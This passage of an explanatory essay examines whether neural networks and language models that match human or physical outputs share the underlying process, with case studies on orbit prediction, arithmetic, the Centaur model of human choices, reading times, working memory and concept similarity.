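Kepler could predict orbits too, by treating them as ellipses. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to many other problems:

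F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further, this time to output the force on a planet. A network that already used masses and distances should have learned this quickly. This network's forces were poor. The researchers then used software to search for the formula that best described its forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the test could be passed.

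They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, its version often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. To predict the next move, a network needs to know only enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, and that seems to be roughly what this one had learned.

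A smaller test used three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, even though the models had been trained on plenty of physics. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces and all three models date from 2025.

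*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main experiment failed partly because of how it coded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the sun. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the network's token codes only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A network that doesn't represent positions accurately enough can't work out distances or a law that depends on them.

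They then trained networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding some noise to make the predictions stable, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, it learned to fit ellipses. The dimensions of the ellipse were readable from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, it was the other way round, and the forces were readable at about 0.999. Two positions are all that Newton's law needs, since over a short time step Δt

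next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is due to the sun's pull.

This is a good criticism of any claim that such networks can't learn physics, but it strengthens the case that matching outputs doesn't settle the process behind them. Networks trained on the same orbits learned either of two procedures, depending on a design choice unrelated to the orbits. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better over long stretches, so anyone who picked the network with the best outputs would have picked the one further from Newton's physics. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on.

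### What wide agreement can show

A defender of behavioural evidence can fairly object that adding numbers below 100 is a tiny task, and that a bigger one rules out a lot more. A table for numbers of up to n digits needs 10²ⁿ entries. For ten-digit numbers that is 10²⁰, or a hundred million entries for every parameter in a network with a trillion of them. The carrying method still needs only the 100 sums of single digits. So a network that reliably adds ten-digit numbers isn't looking the answers up. (Philosophers who imagine a machine that holds whole conversations from a stored table have to set this limit aside.)

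New cases help in the same way. One question about 100 + 1 distinguishes the table from the carrying method, which 10,000 questions in the old range couldn't do. If a model with limited capacity matches people across many varied tasks, including ones far from its training data, that rules out most of the procedures that could have explained a narrow match. Wide agreement is evidence about process, which is why a model such as Centaur, trained on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments, deserves to be taken seriously.

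It still isn't proof, because the human procedure is seldom the only compact one. Estimating the size and fixing the last digit also takes little storage, and so do both ways of predicting an orbit. Correct answers are also weaker evidence of the human method when they come from a machine, because we start with much less reason to expect that method. A teacher who sees a child get a dozen large sums right can reasonably conclude that the child has learned to carry, because the teacher knows how schools teach addition and what mistakes children make.

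Some models also do badly on new cases. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers up to the length seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six published remedies extended the range, some by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues also gave existing models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums.

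That drop alone doesn't show that the model isn't following the rule. Somebody who follows the rule but occasionally slips would also do worse on longer sums. If they got 90% of five-column sums right, they would get about 48% (0.9⁷) of 35-column sums right, which isn't far above the observed 39%. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, an older model that started at 82%, but it scored zero. The easy sums are more telling. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with a correct execution of the rule. In the other 66, the written steps were wrong, so the model must have reached the answer some other way.

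### Evidence that can tell procedures apart

To find out which procedure a machine uses, researchers need observations on which the candidates disagree. For adding two-digit numbers, idealised versions of the three procedures would differ like this:

| Evidence | Stored table | Carrying | Size estimate and last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error patterns | Wrong by any amount, anywhere | Often 10 too low, where there was a carry to forget | 10 too high or too low, with or without a carry |
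| Altered case: 100 + 1 | No entry | 101 | 101 if the estimate still works for larger numbers |
| Inner measurements | A separate answer for each pair | A carry, available after the units | A rough total alongside an exact last digit |
| Intervention on 36 + 59 | Changing one entry affects only that sum | Removing the carry gives 85 | Lowering the estimate by 10 gives 85 |

Errors are often the easiest of these to collect, but it matters where they occur. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Its digits were often wrong by one, a mistake anyone could make by miscounting a carry. But the model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to predict each carry before it writes the columns that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit,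 Wen and colleagues calculate 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the whole-number part, 1, is the correct carry.

They found that the model's internal activity varied smoothly with this number, and that its mistakes clustered where the number was close to the next carry. If the true value is 1.98 and the model estimates 2.01, the digit comes out one too high. A person working from the right carries a whole number, such as 1 or 2, and has no obvious reason to slip more often in those places. So although each mistake looks like one a person might make, the pattern of mistakes doesn't fit the schoolbook method.

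Testing models on altered cases can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary scores. Barman and colleagues gave models 214 school maths problems and asked for a general formula for each, then had them apply their own formula to a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the new problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they used their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. Their similar scores on direct solving therefore didn't mean that they could use their formulas equally well, though the results don't show how either model solved the problems directly.

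Measuring a network's internal activity also has problems, though it seems more direct than comparing outputs. Researchers often use a "probe", a small program trained to read some quantity off that activity. Dalton's probes could read the carries in Olmo-3 quite accurately, but a quantity can be readable without the network using it. Dalton tested whether the model used the carries by altering its internal activity so that it should have continued as if a carry had flipped between 0 and 1. Copying in activity from a matched problem never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. A method that learned which part of the activity to swap succeeded in one of 64 attempts on the earliest version of the model and eight on the final one. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place, or the carry may be spread across the network in a form that the method missed. Liu and colleagues also relied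 on probes for their ellipses and forces, so their networks might not use those quantities either.

The labels that researchers attach to a model's inner activity can also mislead. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an attempt to automate the labelling by having language models name and group the features. For addition, the groups had names such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens", and almost none identified a step in the arithmetic. The grouping missed the two parallel paths that Anthropic had found, yet scored well on the usual measures of quality.

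Successful interventions give the strongest evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active while it produced the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The swap would not have had this effect if the model had stored the answer to the whole question, so the model was using the state as an intermediate step. But a successful intervention supports a claim about only one step of one task. To claim that a machine shares the human process, researchers would also need comparable evidence about people, whose brains are much harder to manipulate in experiments.

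### From fluent machines to people

Some people may also make the faulty inference in reverse, reasoning that because a language model predicts words and talks like a person, perhaps people just predict words too. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) gives that name to the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. He suggests the belief could spread in two ways. People may notice that models and humans use similar language and assume that similar processes produce it. AI terms such as "training data" and "hallucination" may also become the ordinary way to talk about minds, as computer terms did before them.

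If several procedures can produce the same output, knowing which one a machine uses doesn't tell us which one a person uses. For example, someone who learned from the addition study how Claude adds 36 and 59 would be wrong to conclude that schoolchildren do it that way on paper.

Capraro worries that an employer who regards staff as generators of text may find it natural to replace them with a cheaper generator, and that a doctor who sees patients the same way may give too much weight to what they say and too little to how they look. He presents these as hypotheses and says that nobody has yet measured how common the belief is.

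He doesn't object to every comparison. People do predict, imitate one another and recombine what they have learned, and a bad argument for a similarity doesn't prove that there is none. Someone who used brain recordings to argue that people and language models share a particular mechanism would not be making this mistake, and their claim would depend on whether the recordings supported it.

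## A test case: the Centaur model of human choices

Developers usually train language models to imitate people as a first step towards making something useful, but imitation was Centaur's whole purpose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained an existing language model only on the choices people made in psychology experiments. Centaur is therefore a good test of whether a model that closely fits human behaviour also acquires the mental processes that produce it.

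Marcel Binz, who led the work, has described the model in ways that amount to different claims. In Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, he calls it a tool for predicting human behaviour, "like a virtual laboratory", which implies that the model can stand in for experimental participants. In BBC Science Focus' *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, he says that one way to understand cognition is to build models that reproduce "whatever is going on in the human mind". A model could predict choices well and still be a poor substitute for participants, and it could be a good substitute without working as their minds do.

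### Building Centaur

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand, with one document covering a participant's whole session, from the instructions to the last trial. In the two-step task, for example, the participant picks one of two spaceships. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other planet. After landing, the participant picks an alien to trade with and gets either treasure or junk. The document describes every trip in a few short sentences and puts special brackets around each of the participant's choices.

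Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left all of these unchanged and added a small set of new ones. A layer of the original model multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W. The modified layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are much thinner tables and α sets how strongly they count. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W would hold 64 million numbers. The thin tables were only 8 numbers wide, so they would hold 128,000 between them. Over the whole model the additions came to 0.15% of the original parameters, or roughly 100 million numbers. Training them took about five days on one graphics processor. The researchers went through the data only once, because longer training led to overfitting, where a model fits its training data at the expense of new cases.

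The training objective was the cross-entropy loss from the earlier cup-and-shelf example, computed only on the human responses, not on the instructions or outcomes. It did not reward winning treasure, so the model was trained to match participants who kept trading with the worse alien as much as those who learned quickly.

### Predicting the next choice

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Before each test choice, Centaur received everything up to that point, including the participant's real earlier choices, and assigned a probability to the next one. The researchers compared it with plain Llama and with 14 specialised models, most of them psychologists' accounts of how people do a particular kind of task. They then ran similar comparisons on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the average loss for each test,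 with the typical probability of the participant's actual choice in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with a new cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

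Each percentage is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people actually made. A model that gave 90% to one such choice and 40% to the next would score 60%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4.

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. This is impressive for a single model, although the average gain is modest and the comparison slightly favoured Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit their models to each participant separately, whereas here each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants. Centaur, by contrast, could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person.

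Centaur performed well when a new cover story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. It also performed well with three slot machines, after training on tasks with two options and with more than three. The specialised model scored 38% in that test, barely better than picking at random from three, but the researchers had set its parameters on a two-option task. The size of Centaur's lead therefore reflects the specialised model's disadvantage as much as Centaur's ability.

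The logic result is weaker. Binz and colleagues kept logical reasoning out of the training data, then tested Centaur on questions based on the Law School Admission Test. Centaur did better than Llama, but a model that spread its probability evenly over five answers, the usual number on that exam, would have a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. If the experiment kept the five answers, it is too generous to say that Centaur captured human behaviour in this new domain.

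The researchers also built Minitaur, a smaller version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It predicted people's choices well on tasks close to its training data but was less reliable on new ones. Much of Centaur's ability to handle unfamiliar experiments therefore seems to depend on its underlying language model, which was trained on a vast amount of ordinary text.

### Response times, opponents and brain scans

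People tend to take longer over a choice when they are less sure of it. Hick's law makes this precise by relating response time to the entropy of the choice, −Σ p ln p. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 choice 0.33, so the second should be faster. Binz and colleagues calculated entropies from Centaur's probabilities and used them to predict nearly 4 million human response times. They accounted for 87% of the variation, against 75% with Llama's entropies and 77% with the specialised models'. (This measure also gives credit for allowing for stable differences, such as some people being slower than others, so the gaps between the models are more informative than the 87%.)

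In another test, based on a study of simple economic games, Centaur had to predict a player's moves. People had found this harder when the player was an artificial agent, even though its moves statistically matched those of human players. Centaur showed the same weakness, predicting correctly 64% of the time for human players but only 35% for artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the model must have picked up things "that are important for human cognition". The shared weakness is interesting evidence that Centaur resembles people, because a model that was merely good at prediction might not have it. But it may simply reflect Centaur's extra training, which consisted entirely of human choices and included none of the artificial agent's.

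Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They fed Centaur the same trials, recorded its activity, and fitted a separate regression for each participant and brain region. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. In scans of five people reading short sentences, the improvement was only about 0.007 in the correlation, and it wasn't statistically significant at any single layer of the network.

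In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) doubt that this reveals much about how either system works. The brain of someone who has just found treasure has to encode that fact somewhere, and a model that predicts the person's next choice well probably has to encode it too. A regression can link the two encodings even if everything else about the systems differs.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report that language models without Centaur's training can also align closely with brain scans. When software gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task, those models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's alignment with brain scans is therefore little reason to think that it works as people do.

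### Remembering too much

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody had tested the model severely and that it lacks the most basic limits on human thought. One of their tests was digit span, the longest list of digits that someone can repeat after seeing or hearing it once. People's digit span is about seven.

Accounts differ on how many digits Centaur can recall. A news report from *Science*, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), puts the number at up to 256. Peters (2025), in *Lecture 18* of an Edinburgh course on cognitive science, cites the second version of the preprint and gives perfect recall of lists of up to 64. Both could be right, since the longest list a model ever recalls may be much longer than the longest it recalls reliably, and the preprint went through at least three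 versions. Either number is far beyond what people can normally recall. Centaur's failures were also odd because, according to Peters, it either kept or lost a whole list, whereas people usually lose a few digits or swap two.

Centaur probably inherited this memory from Llama, since *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports spans of over 50 digits even for smaller language models. Little in the extra training would have reduced it. Peters notes that the original evaluation used lists of a certain length, and on those Centaur matched people better than the specialised models did. Centaur seems to have learned how people respond to lists like the ones in its data without acquiring the memory limit that produces those responses.

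Griffiths is one of Centaur's authors, and this result fits rather well with his account of human limits, described earlier. A human limit applies to every list, including those no experimenter has tried. Binz and colleagues describe Psych-101 as mostly about learning and decision-making, and they plan to add more kinds of experiment. Data on longer lists might well correct Centaur's digit span, but somebody would then have to find and correct the next missing limit.

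Bowers and his colleagues also got Centaur to give response times of 1 millisecond, less time than a signal from the eye takes to reach the brain. Some documents in Psych-101 include times in milliseconds, and Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur predicts such a time as it would any other token. The model can write "900" without spending 900 milliseconds on the task.

Peters adds that the critics instructed the model to have perfect memory. A real participant given that instruction would still forget the digits. A defender could say that the model is right to play somebody with perfect memory when asked, but the claim in the Nature paper was that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language.

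### Predicting people from their habits

A model can predict someone quite well without knowing what they are doing. Suppose a person choosing between two slot machines repeats their last choice 84% of the time. A model that knows nothing else about the person or the machines has an average loss of

−(0.84 ln 0.84 + 0.16 ln 0.16) = 0.44

which happens to equal Centaur's average over all the experiments. This participant is invented, but the sum shows how far habit alone can go.

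Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the description of the task from the record of earlier choices. Centaur outperformed specialised models even when the text contained no task. On some other tasks, it did worse than them without the record of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices. People do repeat themselves, so a good model of people should include this. But a model that relies on it too much will miss how people respond to the task, which is usually what the psychologist wanted to study.

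Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried something similar on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, deleted everything except the past choices in another, and in a third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes this as an order to choose option A, but the paper gives the letter J.) A model that followed this order would predict the real participants' choices very badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both with this order and with no instructions. With only the past choices left, it did better than the specialised models on two of the four.

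Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its behaviour with the letter J is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the text still recorded a participant pressing other keys, and Centaur had been trained to predict participants. A person who read the same record and had to bet on the next key would soon ignore the instruction too. A fairer test would give Centaur the instruction and then let it make every choice itself. Centaur also predicted people significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, as Liu and Ding acknowledge, so it was making some use of what they removed.

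The results with the instructions deleted are harder to explain away, and they are consistent with what Xie and Zhu found. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the wider programme, but the study does enough to "shift the burden of proof". Live Science sent questions to the Centaur team and had received no response when it published.

### Playing without a human record

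In the prediction tests, Centaur always had a real person's earlier choices as input. A model that replaces participants would not have these, so Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own previous choices. They rightly call this a much stronger test.

One experiment was the horizon task. Participants make four instructed plays on two slot machines, then get either one free play or six. People with six are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. In the two-step task, Centaur's strategy varied from run to run, as it does from person to person. In some runs it repeated choices that had been rewarded, in others it took account of where each spaceship usually flies, and in the rest it did some of both.

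Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task, but got a different result. When Centaur made its own choices, it didn't show the difference people show between having one choice left and having six. Its rate of good choices also didn't rise over the six, as people's does. The results may conflict partly because the teams used different measures. Binz and colleagues compared rewards and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at the choices one by one. Rewards can match even when choices differ, since a player who is fairly good throughout can earn as much as one who starts badly and finishes well. But this doesn't explain why only one team found humanlike exploration. It seems unlikely that Namazova and colleagues simply misused the model, since they thank Binz for feedback on using and evaluating it.

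They also tried a task in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 trials. People notice and switch within several trials. Centaur switched only weakly on average over 32 runs. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. Plain Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted more convincingly when it played by itself. This result deserves less weight because the comparison was with data from a simple learning formula, not people.

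It does illustrate how a model can predict people's choices well but play badly. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials and wrong mainly around the swap, but if the same model has to play, it will keep making the same choice forever.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data, participants sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur made substantially more mistakes than people did, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the correct one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that Centaur's answers to moral scenarios correlated better with people's answers than two older GPT models' answers did, but that the language models, including Centaur, didn't consistently follow human responses when the researchers reworded the scenarios.

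Some researchers still want to use Centaur to generate data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) mentions "recent iterations" of the model and says that data from models of this kind is often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, but it insists on continual checks against real people. It is unclear which iterations these are, because the project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* listed no successor in May 2026. With such checks, Centaur may be useful for trying out a study's design before recruiting anyone, but a psychologist who used no human participants at all would be taking a considerable risk.

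### From prediction to explanation

Orr and colleagues want a theory of the mind to rule out some patterns of behaviour, so even a perfect simulation wouldn't satisfy them. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern from made-up data as readily as it learned the real one. They call the model "not even wrong" because, if its predictions had turned out badly, nobody could have said which idea about human thinking was at fault.

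Da Pelo and colleagues think Centaur could easily lead people to make a related mistake, which they call the "ascription fallacy". The mistake is to see that a machine's answer matches a person's and conclude that the same theory explains both.

Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur isn't yet a theory. They describe turning it into one as the next step, and give an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this explanation scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5.

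The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. Suppose the best expert likes only product A, and the two weakest experts like only product B. The formula favours B by two ratings to one, but people sometimes went with the best expert, and Centaur's predictions reflected this. So the researchers changed the formula to a weighted average of the number of positive ratings and the best expert's opinion. The new formula, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

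This is a good answer to the complaint that prediction can't contribute to explanation, but it doesn't make Centaur itself an explanation. Centaur also may not be necessary for such work. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a later system, GeCCo, in which a language model writes readable cognitive models as code, without training on human choices. Those models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handmade models.

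The claim that Centaur predicts human choices therefore holds, at least for experiments fairly similar to those in Psych-101 and when the model is given a person's earlier choices. Simulation works in some experiments and fails in others, and nobody can yet tell in advance which. There is no good evidence that Centaur uses the same process as humans, and its digit span is evidence that its short-term memory works differently. If anything in the project describes how people decide, it is probably the short formula about the experts, whose steps psychologists can check against new participants.

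## How closely language models resemble people

A language model can match people at one ability and differ from them at another. Centaur, for example, predicted people's choices well but recalled far longer lists of digits than anyone can. Researchers therefore have to compare models with people one ability at a time, and it makes little sense to ask how humanlike the models are in general.

### Predicting the next word

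People read a word faster when they could see it coming. To study this, psychologists need a number for how predictable each word was. They used to get it by asking people to complete sentences such as "I purchased a ...", but it would take many millions of answers to measure rare completions such as "cassowary". A language model gives a probability for every word, and researchers convert this into surprisal:

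surprisal = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Surprisal is the same as the loss for a single word in the cup-and-shelf example, except for the base of the logarithm.

The reading times come from experiments in which each keystroke reveals the next word, or in which a camera tracks how long the eyes rest on each word. Researchers first predict these times from things that slow readers anyway, such as the length of the word, and then add surprisal:

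reading time = baseline + b × surprisal

Researchers choose the value of b that fits best. The more the fit improves when they add surprisal to the baseline, the closer the language model's predictions are to the readers'.

In earlier studies, models that were better at predicting text also fitted people's reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this reversed in work from about 2022, when further gains in prediction started to make the fit worse. The paper shows the same rise and fall in two collections of reading times. An earlier paper by Oh and another colleague found the best fit at about two billion training tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

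The fit gets worse with the newer models because their advantage over readers is much bigger for some words than for others. If all their surprisals were half as large, b would double and the fit would stay the same. According to Oh and Linzen, the uneven advantage comes from two kinds of memory.

The first is long-term memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ...", a model that has learned the answer might assign "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits of surprisal. A reader who has no idea might assign it 1 in 1,000, or 10 bits, and will slow down on reaching it. (These probabilities are invented.) An English-speaking child hears at most 100 million words by age 12, while developers train models on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also forget much less of what they read. In one analysis of reading times, the models' surprisal was far too low for proper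 names, and the mismatch was worse for larger models. Training on some biology or physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, but too much of this training made them worse.

This counts slightly against the idea that imitation should produce a humanlike mind. Training rewards a model for matching what writers wrote, and the person who wrote the sentence about Elvis knew his birthplace or looked it up. A model that does well across millions of writers acquires their combined knowledge, which makes it a poor match for any one reader.

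The second is short-term memory. A transformer can go back to every earlier word in its input, and the older words don't fade. When a passage repeats, models give its words probabilities near 1, whereas people speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. People also struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", because at "ate" they have to work out which of three animals did the eating. The models' surprisal doesn't account for how much readers slow down there, or for the trouble they have with "The old man the boat", where most readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again when it turns out to be the verb. Oh and Linzen suggest that models may keep track of several possible sentence structures at once.

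In the Tupelo example, the difference between the model and a person is arguably one of degree, since someone with an encyclopaedic education and a perfect memory could do the same. That explanation fits the boat example less well, because a system that keeps several structures open follows a different procedure from a reader who commits to one and backtracks.

The evidence for the two causes is still thin, and Oh and Linzen call it observational and preliminary. Most of the reading data come from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. Some studies have intervened on the models, and several found that models fit the reading data better after researchers weakened their access to earlier words, though not all agree. To test the role of long-term memory, Oh and Linzen propose measuring how long people take to read factual sentences and then asking whether they knew the facts. Both causes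 correspond to limits on Griffiths's list, since people have only one lifetime to read in and must hold each sentence in a single brain.

Language models may also retrieve earlier words somewhat as human readers do, though they have far more words to draw on. University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* describes work by a researcher named Lewis on the internal patterns by which transformers retrieve earlier words. These patterns predict how long people's eyes will rest on particular words, even though nobody trained the models to do this.

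### Working memory and control

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* compares the scores of six open models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with published human scores on standard psychological tests. The researchers varied the prompts because small changes in wording can alter a model's score. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Six models | People (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
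| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember digits while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one two turns ago | 68–89% | 91% |
| Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes | 12–32% | 77% |
| Respond to the middle letter when its neighbours conflict | about 40–60% | 93–96% |

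The models did far better than people at storing information in working memory, but worse at sorting cards and ignoring distractions. People with a large working memory usually do fairly well at the other two tasks too.

Versions of the models that write out their reasoning did much better with the conflicting letters. One Llama model went from 47% to 91%, and a larger Qwen model from 64% to 98.5%. The reasoning versions often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person less than half a second. Reasoning helped much less with the cards, where the best result was 53%, even with advice on strategy in the prompt.

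These models date from 2024 and 2025 and most are small, so the low scores don't show the limits of current systems. The high scores are also hard to compare with human memory, because the digits stay in the model's input while it answers. A person reading the list from paper might be a fairer comparison than one reciting from memory, but that doesn't fit very well either, because anyone could read 15 digits backwards from paper and one of the models never managed it.

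### Judging what is alike

Psychologists can learn how people organise their concepts by showing them three things and asking which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk. They go together if the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third item is wine.

A computer can turn many such choices into a small set of dimensions. For example, each object could have a score for "food" and one for "drink": tomato (2, 0), milk (1, 2), wine (1, 2) and table (0, 0). The similarity of two objects is found by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding up the results. Milk and wine score 5, tomato and milk score 2, and any pair that includes the table scores 0. In the real method, the computer starts without any labels and searches for the scores that best predict the choices.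 Researchers name the dimensions afterwards.

The 2019 paper used about 1.45 million judgements of 1,854 objects. The collection of human judgements later grew to 4.7 million, from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Du and others had two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, make the same kind of judgement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the models' judgements yielded 66 dimensions, which aligned strongly with the human ones. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". They also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

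This is an impressive result for ChatGPT-3.5, which had only processed text. Ku and colleagues describe something similar for GPT-4, whose similarity ratings for colours and for spoken consonants reproduced the human patterns although it had never seen or heard anything. People's writing evidently contains a good deal of information about how things look and sound, but not all of it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of a Llama model to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions were less than 67.67% accurate, the estimated maximum given how often people disagree with each other. The model diverged from people on dimensions that depend on vision.

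A match on one task also doesn't show that a model has one stable set of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the same concepts with three tasks: listing features, choosing among three items, and rating pairs. People's answers produced much the same structure on each task. The structure from the model's feature lists explained 78% to 89% of the variation in the human structures, but the structure from its pair ratings explained only 14% to 51%. Newer models may be more consistent, but Du's experiment couldn't test this because it used only one of the three tasks, odd-one-out choices.

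Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, looked for the source of a resemblance. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. If people's sense of numbers and brightness is a guide, distant years should seem closer together than recent ones. Li and colleagues measured the distance between two years on the same side of 2025 as

| log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j| |

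With natural logarithms, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, while 1605 and 1615 are only 0.02 apart. For most models, this distance predicted the ratings better than two alternatives did, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. (The researchers fixed the reference year at 2025. When they estimated it from the ratings, five models gave fairly clear answers, between 2010 and 2024.)

Li and colleagues found that software which only represents the meaning of text already spaces years unevenly, so the training text probably supplies part of the pattern. People write much more about 2015 than about 1615, and a model could pick up the pattern from that alone, without anything like a person's experience of time passing. The researchers think shared data and similar ways of encoding information in networks and brains explain the resemblance, but they warn that other internal structures could be alien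 to us.

### Time spent on problems

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) describes a study in which Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko of MIT gave seven types of problem to people and to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' working, because a model's time depends mostly on its hardware. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

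*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that token counts and people's times have an average correlation of 0.57 across problems of the same type and a correlation of 0.97 across types. The first figure means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² = 0.32). The second is very high, but it compares only seven averages. We'd also expect a high correlation across types for almost any system that works step by step. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two for practically everyone, so two solvers can find the same problems hard without having anything else in common.

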